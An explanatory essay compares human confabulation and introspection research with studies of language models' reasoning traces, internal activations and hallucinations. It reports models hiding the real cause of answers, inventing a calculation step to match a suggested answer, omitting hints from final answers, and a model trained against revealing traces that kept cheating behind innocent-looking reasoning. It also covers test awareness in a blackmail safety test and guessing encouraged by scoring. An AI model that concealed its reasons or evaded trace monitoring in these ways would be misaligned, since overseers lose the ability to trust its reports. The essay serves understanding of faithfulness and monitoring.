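The classic evidence comes from *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked why, people gave reasons such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when an interviewer suggested that it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

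In another study, students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later answer. Someone who has just learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, may be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. These pairs roughly doubled the rate of intended answers, from 10 to 20 percent, but students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

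Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what caused a choice, but infer it from general ideas about why people choose things. Outsiders who knew only the situation tended to name the same causes as the participants. On this view, a shopper who says she chose stockings for their knit is guessing at her reasons as a stranger would, though her guess may be right.

The most dramatic cases come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of one such patient, known as P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. His left hemisphere controlled his speech and his right hand. When he picked out related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel goes with the snow, which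 the speaking hemisphere hadn't seen. P.S. explained without hesitation that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Healthy people will also explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. One participant said they liked earrings, though the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any.

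Critics reply that such errors arise under special conditions. P.S. had had brain surgery, and the photograph experiment relied on a conjuring trick. Each shopper also saw the stockings in only one arrangement, and the effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers' choices. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) add that the shoppers' reasons may have been accurate but incomplete. If people look from left to right and tend to think slightly better of whatever they looked at last, position influences their opinion of the quality, and that opinion determines their choice. A shopper who says "It seemed better made" is then accurately reporting the immediate cause of the choice.

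People can also do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided the participant through a careful description of how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. So the information was often available, but people hadn't looked for it. We still don't know how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because outside a laboratory usually nobody knows the real cause.

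### Planting a hint

With a model, researchers can plant the cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. The result is a measure of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated line of reasoning reports what actually caused the answer:

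faithfulness rate = answers that switched to the hint and mention it ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not reasoning models but wrote out steps when prompted. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the written steps contained no mention of the letter and gave reasons for whichever answer the model had picked. The hidden influence was an option's position, as with the stockings.

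Training models to reason at length reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

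A newer study found higher rates of acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

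DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its earlier result. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. The criterion matters a great deal. In his main method, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace relied on the hint. His second method first searched the trace for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

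| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

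A trace can contain both a mention of the professor and a claim to be working the problem out independently, yet still end with the professor's answer. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Similarly, a shopper might say she noticed the order of the stockings but wasn't swayed by it. No way of scoring such cases is neutral, so a single faithfulness figure means little without the scoring rule.

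Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and if the model switches at random to one of the three other options, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time. In such a case, a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't omitting a reason for the switch.

The final answer, which users read, is much less informative than the trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of traces referred to the hint but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this as the models suppressing what they recognised, though they may also leave the hint out because their training favours short, direct answers. Either way, someone who sees only an answer that omits the hint would not know it was involved.

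### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. The Anthropic researchers who found the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it adds 36 and 59 internally, and compared this process with the model's own explanation.

The model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One combined something near 36 with something near 60 to estimate an answer of roughly 92. The other dealt only with the final digits, and worked like a memorized table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but if the first narrows the answer to between, say, 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

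When asked how it had got 95, the model gave the explanation taught in schools, that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to add in whatever way made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders would have given the same explanation, since carrying the one is the obvious guess.

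However, the model gave this explanation after answering immediately, so it had no written working to report. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the one" before answering may actually use the 15, just as the written "1200" was used in the problem about John's books.

A written step can still be fake. In another case from the same research, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Its activations showed that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4. This is worse than leaving out a hint, because the model presents a number as the result of a calculation it never did.

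### What an incomplete trace is worth

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Fazl Barez and colleagues, uses such cases to argue that a trace alone can't explain a model's answer. Under the paper's definition, the answer must depend on the steps in a faithful trace, and the trace must include every critical cause of the answer. Sound reasoning is a looser requirement, since a faithful record of a bad argument would contain a bad argument.

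Traces can fail in less obvious ways than the cosine example. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 when it should be 13, then add up the sides using 13 a few lines later without mentioning a correction. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. In another experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12, so it evidently had other ways of reaching the answer.

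Inaccurate traces are a concern because people already rely on them. In one study, GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers about written reasoning and labeled 21.7 percent as depending on traces being a true account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40 percent. When people checked a sample of 100 papers, they sometimes found no such claim where GPT-4o had found one, so the overall figure may be somewhat too high.

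Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests exaggerate the problem by counting incomplete accounts as false. A hint might lead a model to consider option C first and write down arguments for it, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The trace would leave out why C came up but include the reasoning that led to the answer. Newell and Shanks defend the people who chose stockings in almost the same way. I think this defence works in both cases, though it doesn't apply to the invented cosine.

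A second objection is that the tests use hints that are too easy to follow. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any working, so it can use the hint without mentioning it. If the hint instead gave the right option as the remainder after a seven-step sum, a model that couldn't do the sum in a single pass would have to write it out, and anyone reading the trace would see it. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and at Google DeepMind have similarly argued that traces are most informative when a task can't be done without them. Such tasks include most of the misbehaviour people worry about, since it tends to take planning. Even an incomplete trace can help detect this misbehaviour if it contains some sign of the plan.

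*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts much of this and recommends judging traces task by task, but it points out that training can break the connection between a model's traces and the real causes of its decisions. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for traces that revealed cheating, the model learned to write innocent-looking traces and kept cheating. The paper also rejects the idea that models deserve the same leniency as people. Others can check a doctor's explanation against records and test results but have no right to inspect the doctor's brain, whereas researchers are free to inspect a model's activations.

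### Turning activations into sentences

Activations are hard to interpret directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate them into English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the original list of numbers. Training rewards the pair for getting close:

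score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions of a model's activations can sound very much like thoughts. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In a run where Claude declined and wrote nothing about being tested, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls the activations Claude's thoughts.

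Part of that voice comes from how the researchers started the training. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many short texts, and trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations. The instructions asked what a language model reading each text must be "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, and that the style of the summaries lasted through the rest of training. When they skipped this stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, so accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't require readable English, let alone a stream of thought.

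The starting data doesn't explain everything, though. The printed example of a summary reads like notes on a history text and doesn't use "I". The first person probably appears because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, which already tends to speak as Claude. The systems also scored only 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and later training roughly doubled how much of each activation the descriptions captured.

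There is also evidence that the content of the descriptions, as opposed to their voice, reflects something that affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment, instructions in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is much like a hint test in which the researchers can find the unmentioned cause and change it, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

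In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the calculator, and evidence from a separate method of tracing its computation supported this.

But the descriptions also contain made-up details. One about the carrot poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Another named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention, though the text was about Korean historical records. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anyone can check these claims by reading the text, but nobody can check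 that way whether Claude suspected a test.

To get around this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect how much the model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made a test more realistic, and more often when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16 percent of runs of a test of destructive coding and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Claude never wrote about being suspicious in the coding test. A run counted if any of 50 sampled tokens showed such signs, so the percentages help compare situations but don't measure how strong the suspicion was.

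The verbalizer has an advantage over P.S.'s left hemisphere because it does receive the signal it is explaining. But it is a fluent language model that must produce an explanation every time, so it may add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers accept this and try to confirm its explanations by other methods.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

Another approach is to ask the model about its internal state and check whether that state helped cause its answer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. An account by Google's Gemini of how it wrote a short poem about elephants fails this test. The account included brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini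 had no way of doing. It most likely imitates how human writers describe their work.

Gemini meets the proposed standard in a simpler case. The researchers set its temperature low or high, then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence which setting they had used. At the low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At the high setting it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the judgement, so the report was causally connected to the setting. Gemini wasn't always right, but the proposal is about what kind of report would count, not how accurate Gemini's reports are.

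But you could have made the same judgement by reading the sentence. For many people, introspection means access to your own mind that others don't have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore adds the condition that the connection must be internal and not run through the model's own output. It also requires the model to represent the state internally as a state, such as "a thought about love", instead of just having an urge to say "love". The temperature case fails the first of these extra conditions. Which definition is better depends on what it is for. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, much of what people call introspection is closer to Gemini reading its own sentence than to private access.

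### Injecting a thought

To test for the stricter kind, Anthropic's researchers added patterns to a model's activations. To make a pattern representing bread, for example, they recorded the activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. They told the model that they might inject a thought, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. A model made more likely to write about bread could easily answer "bread" if asked what it was thinking about. Asking first whether it detects a thought makes it harder to pass the test this way.

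When researchers injected a thought into Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the model reported it and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. When the researchers injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model described something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

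Reporting that a concept was injected and naming it may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 14 percent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". In Lederman and Mahowald's interpretation, the model detects that something is unusual but makes up an account of what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Even the reports of an injection need some caution, because at one of the better settings the same model also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

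Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the signal is about the model's own state. In the original design, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would do just as well. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, which might do better. They also note that a one-line program could report "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. The report would be accurate and have the right cause, but few people would call it introspection.

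A model's denials aren't reliable either. Qwen-32B almost never reported injected thoughts until Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, put a document in its prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection then rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of this underreporting to training. When researchers removed the part of Gemma3-27B's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports rose from zero to 7.3 percent. But post-training also seems to create the ability to detect injected thoughts. The base version of the same model reported them about 40 percent of the time whether or not there were any.

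None of these trials involves a decision. The Anthropic researchers came closest with an experiment that resembles the swapped photographs. They asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the reply themselves with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually replied that the word was an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often if they had injected the pattern for bread into its activations before the reply. Injecting the pattern afterward didn't have this effect, so Claude's answer apparently depended on signs of an intention in its earlier activations. After accepting the word, Claude also made up an explanation of why it had come to mind.

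## Is a model's hallucination the same thing as human confabulation?

When Claude accepted "bread" as its own word and made up a reason for it, it did what psychologists call confabulating. People confabulate when they produce a false memory or explanation without realising that it is false. Many researchers now prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" as the term for models' false statements about the world. The best-known human confabulators have brain damage that seems to have removed a check on their memory. If the comparison with models holds, it would support the error claim, which blames hallucinations on a missing or weak checker.

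### Patients who confabulate

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm burst in her brain. She believed that she was working there and kept walking out of therapy sessions to see her patients. Another patient, a young lawyer with an inflamed brain, searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Such patients have severe memory loss and are confused about the date and where they are, but most of their false ideas come from things they used to do. They aren't lying. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, people who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction.

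Doctors call a confabulation spontaneous if nothing prompts it and provoked if it answers a direct question, as *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* explains. For example, a patient asked about recent events may claim that she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital (*False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*). Healthy people sometimes confabulate under questioning too. Schnider distinguishes four types of confabulation: wrong items in memory tests, plausible false statements in conversation ("momentary confabulations"), false ideas that patients act on, and rare fantastic stories that make no sense. A chatbot's invented reference looks most like a momentary confabulation.

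*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes evidence against the idea that these patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. When researchers ask them what they did on 13 March 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, the patients say they don't know, as most healthy people would. Wishful thinking may explain why some confabulations are pleasant, but others are dark. Schnider accepts that embarrassment causes some momentary confabulations, but he found no link between embarrassment and the psychiatrist's kind.

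### What the damage removes

Remembering last weekend usually takes some searching and checking of what turns up. Psychologists call this strategic retrieval, and several of them think that confabulation begins when it fails. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which an "editor" compares each retrieved memory with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task. If the editor is faulty, the person gives unchecked answers. The editor does much the same job as nostalgebraist's critic.

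Schnider thinks the fault comes earlier. He tests for it with a long series of pictures, some of which appear twice. On the first run, participants report repeats, which they can do by familiarity alone. They then see the same pictures again and report only repeats within the second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they need some sense of whether they saw it earlier in this run or only in the first. Healthy people find this easy. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false reports on the second run, and they stop confabulating when their scores recover. Patients with equally bad memories who don't confabulate do no worse on the second run than on the first.

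When patients of this kind have damage in only one place, it is in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or in areas directly connected to it. Schnider proposes that this region filters out memories that don't belong to the present. In healthy people, brain recordings show a distinct response to the misleading pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the responses associated with recognising a picture.

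On tests of executive functions, such as planning and self-control, these patients do about as well as equally forgetful patients who don't confabulate. They can learn which of two faces will have a target on its nose, but they have trouble switching when the target moves to the other face. Schnider therefore suspects that the filter uses the same signal the brain produces when an expected reward fails to arrive. His theory leaves open why only a minority of people with damage in this region confuse reality for long, and why nearly all of those who do eventually recover.

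These patients may be the best human example of a generator running without a checker. The check they have lost acts before the person has recognised the memory, so it isn't a conscious critic. It also doesn't test whether the memory is true. The psychiatrist really had treated patients, but she lacked the sense that this was over. A model that named last year's champion as this year's would be making a similar mistake, but inventing a stranger's birthday is a different one. Schnider also found that this check is faulty in only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations, the kind most like a chatbot's. Failed strategic retrieval is a better candidate explanation for those confabulations.

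### Whether the word fits

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no outside cause, such as a voice in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model can't hallucinate in this sense because it doesn't perceive anything. They prefer "confabulation" because a model makes things up, and because they think the word doesn't imply consciousness. The first reason is good, but the second is less convincing because human confabulators sincerely believe what they say.

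Smith and colleagues also compare models to the brain's left hemisphere when damage to the right hemisphere stops it from checking the left. In this analogy, a doctor who reviews a model's output does the right hemisphere's job. Having doctors review output is sensible, but the anatomical comparison is imprecise. Evidence from Schnider's patients suggests that a region much smaller than the right hemisphere matters, at least for the most serious form of confabulation.

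de Boer and colleagues find the likeness in behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with something that suits the context, and leading questions make both less reliable. Eyewitnesses may remember broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. In a similar way, a model is more likely to produce falsehoods when a user asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism. But de Boer and colleagues consider the mechanisms fundamentally different, because a language model has no memories of its own life to confuse and no executive control to break down. They keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software such as Whisper, which sometimes writes down words nobody spoke when a recording is silent or noisy.

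Even the likeness in behaviour is weaker than it looks, because confabulating patients leave many gaps unfilled. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. Confabulating patients tend to say "I don't know" to questions this obscure. Some models do too. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that 57 models made up answers about invented species at rates from 0.5 to 92 percent.

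The three dates also differ from one another, whereas the psychiatrist kept returning to the same belief. Some machine-learning researchers use "confabulation" only for unstable answers like these. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for the arbitrary answers a model gives when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which can change from one attempt to the next. A falsehood learned from the training text would be more likely to be repeated each time. De Boer and colleagues don't count that as confabulation either, since the model is simply misinformed.

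### Dreams, indifference and a different process

Andrej Karpathy would keep the word "hallucination" and apply it to everything a model writes, because "hallucination is all LLMs do". He describes the output as a dream started by the prompt, and says people object only when the dream turns out to be false. He is right that the same sampling loop produces true and false sentences. But people also reconstruct their memories partly from general expectations, which produces accurate memories as well as false ones. Benzon (2023), in *A quick remark on so-called “hallucinations” in LLMs and humans*, goes further and suggests that making things up is people's natural way of talking. He thinks they tie their words to reality largely because this helps them communicate. So having a single process for truth and falsehood doesn't set models apart from people, and it can't explain why some models hallucinate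 much more than others.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, thinks the errors have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a model reconstructs which words are likely and, he writes, never checks its facts. De Boer and colleagues would agree that the processes differ, but his point about checking is out of date. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, considered each letter and correctly answered 1. Marcus also predicted that a model trained on perfect data would still make some errors, and a mathematical proof supports that prediction.

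In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk that is indifferent to the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Frankfurt's definition fits a base model, since its training rewards matching existing text whether or not the text is true. It fits less well after later training, because developers often reward correct answers. A model trained this way is more like a student who would much rather be right but guesses in an exam because wrong answers lose no marks.

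### Does a model know that it is guessing?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), Scott Alexander compares models to a student who has to write about the cotton gin but knows nothing about it. The student credits the machine to Thomas Edison in 1910 and cites a historian called John Smith. Handing in this essay has a tiny chance of earning a better mark, but most people would be too embarrassed to do it. Alexander writes that models have no shame and that their whole training consists of guessing.

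Unlike the psychiatrist, a student who bluffs knows she is making up her answer. If models resemble the student in this respect too, "confabulation" is the wrong word. Alexander thinks they do, because researchers who look inside a hallucinating model find activity in features related to deception. He almost called his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. Like his friends, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from lying, which it limits to cases where a model knowingly produces a falsehood to achieve some other aim. That excludes a model that writes "John Smith" when it has no better answer.

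Published tests of such lie detectors support only part of Alexander's argument. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* trained one on the activations of a small model, Mistral-7B, as it produced facts and lies. The detector responded to hallucinations, giving low honesty scores when the model listed the ingredients of a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion" and higher ones when it listed those of a Caesar salad.

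But it also responded when the model wrote fiction, or even correct computer code. It responded much more to a program to print "do as i say" ten times than to one to print "hello world", a standard beginner's exercise. It also responded much more to a subtraction problem about "qubiots" than to the same problem about dollars. The experimenter suggests that it detects when the model is doing something other than recalling facts.

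Mistral-7B is an old, small model, but newer work has found similar problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for deception in AI, tested existing detectors on text that contained falsehoods without intent to deceive. The detectors often responded to sarcasm, and to a model repeating a deceptive line as an actor would in rehearsal. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models to detect their own lies. The models did well on the types of lie they had trained on but much less well on others, apparently because they had learned the surface features of each type.

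"Deception" features that become active during a hallucination are therefore weak evidence that the model is aware of bluffing, since they may indicate only that it isn't retrieving a familiar fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion about internal signals of truth in general. Alexander's account of guessing doesn't depend on the deception evidence, though, because a system can follow a policy of guessing even if nothing inside it represents the guess as a bluff.

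### How training produces confident falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues start with an ideal case, a base model whose training text contains no errors. It should learn spelling and grammar well, because the same patterns recur throughout the text. Birthdays have no such pattern, so if the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays.

Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, where a statement passes if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, roughly:

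share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × share of the test it gets wrong

A base model that misjudges 10 percent of the statements should write falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. (The exact formula subtracts two terms. One is small if there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The other is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things turn out to be true.)

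For facts without a pattern, they also derive a simpler rule:

share of false answers ≥ about the share of training facts that appear exactly once

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared at all. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to see many new ones.

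Alexander writes that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, but for base training this isn't quite right. The penalty grows as the model gives the actual next token less probability:

penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the actual token)

If we treat a date as a single token for simplicity, a model with no information about someone's birthday gets its lowest average penalty, about 5.9, by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it put 90 percent on one date and divided the rest among the others, its average penalty would be about 8.2. Base training therefore discourages overconfidence. The uncertainty is hidden only when the software draws a date, and the text then gives "10 September" as flatly as it would give Einstein's birthday.

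janus blamed sampling for turning a model's guesses into established facts, and this is one way it happens. But the proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time. It would apply equally to a system that produced whole documents at once, so the trouble isn't only that a word like "Lima" commits the model to whatever follows.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable after further training. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program could answer a fixed list of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They think developers' models keep guessing largely because of how tests score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a version for general readers, uses the birthday example again to show that guessing a random date has a 1-in-365 chance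 of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" has none.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the chance of being right and c is the cost of being wrong, then:

average score for answering = p − c × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). When a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75 percent. Someone who is 60 percent sure and answers anyway will lose an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6).

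| Chance of being right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Such scoring can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranked slightly above GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

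They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. With the rule stated, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy. This result suggests that a model's readiness to guess depends partly on its instructions. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from scoring, since developers also use other tests and train against falsehoods directly.

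### A filter that lets guesses through

Kalai and colleagues also tried adding a checker. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, as the error claim predicts, but they also gave fewer right answers because the check rejected some of those too. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the checker out, so the incentive to guess may be one reason models lack one.

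People who describe hallucinations as unfiltered thought are right that fluency doesn't depend on truth. Patients like the psychiatrist can justify what they do with invented stories, and a base model writes an unknown birthday as smoothly as a famous one. But a filter can only apply the standard it is given. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence, optimized only for accuracy, would still answer "10 September" when it didn't have the birthday, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct and declining to answer has none.

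In people too, scoring can change the number of false reports even when the filter stays the same. One of Schnider's patients was so wary of the second run of pictures that he said no to every one, and so made no false reports. When he retook the test, the examiners told him that correct recognitions would count as well as correct rejections. The usual confusion then appeared, which showed that his caution had hidden a damaged filter. Accuracy scoring can have the opposite effect on a model, leading it to give false answers even though its filter works.

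## Can a model tell what it knows from what it is making up?

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" helps most if something in the model distinguishes facts it has learned from guesses. People have at least two checks of this kind. The feeling of knowing is a sense that an answer is in memory, even when it won't come to mind. Source monitoring is working out where a piece of information came from, such as whether a friend mentioned a party or you only dreamed about it.

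In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, he asked whether they felt they knew the answer anyway, and then gave them a multiple-choice version. They did better on the questions they felt they knew. The feeling therefore partly reflects what is in memory, although it can't come from examining the answer, which they haven't yet recalled.

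The feeling of knowing an answer comes partly from how familiar the question is. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems, then gave them less than a second to decide whether to recall an answer or work it out. People chose recall more often when they had seen the same numbers many times, even if the operation had changed and they had never learned the answer. A question about a famous person may also feel answerable because the name is familiar.

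### A familiar name

The 2025 Anthropic study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes also examined what determines whether the model answers a question about a person. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up.

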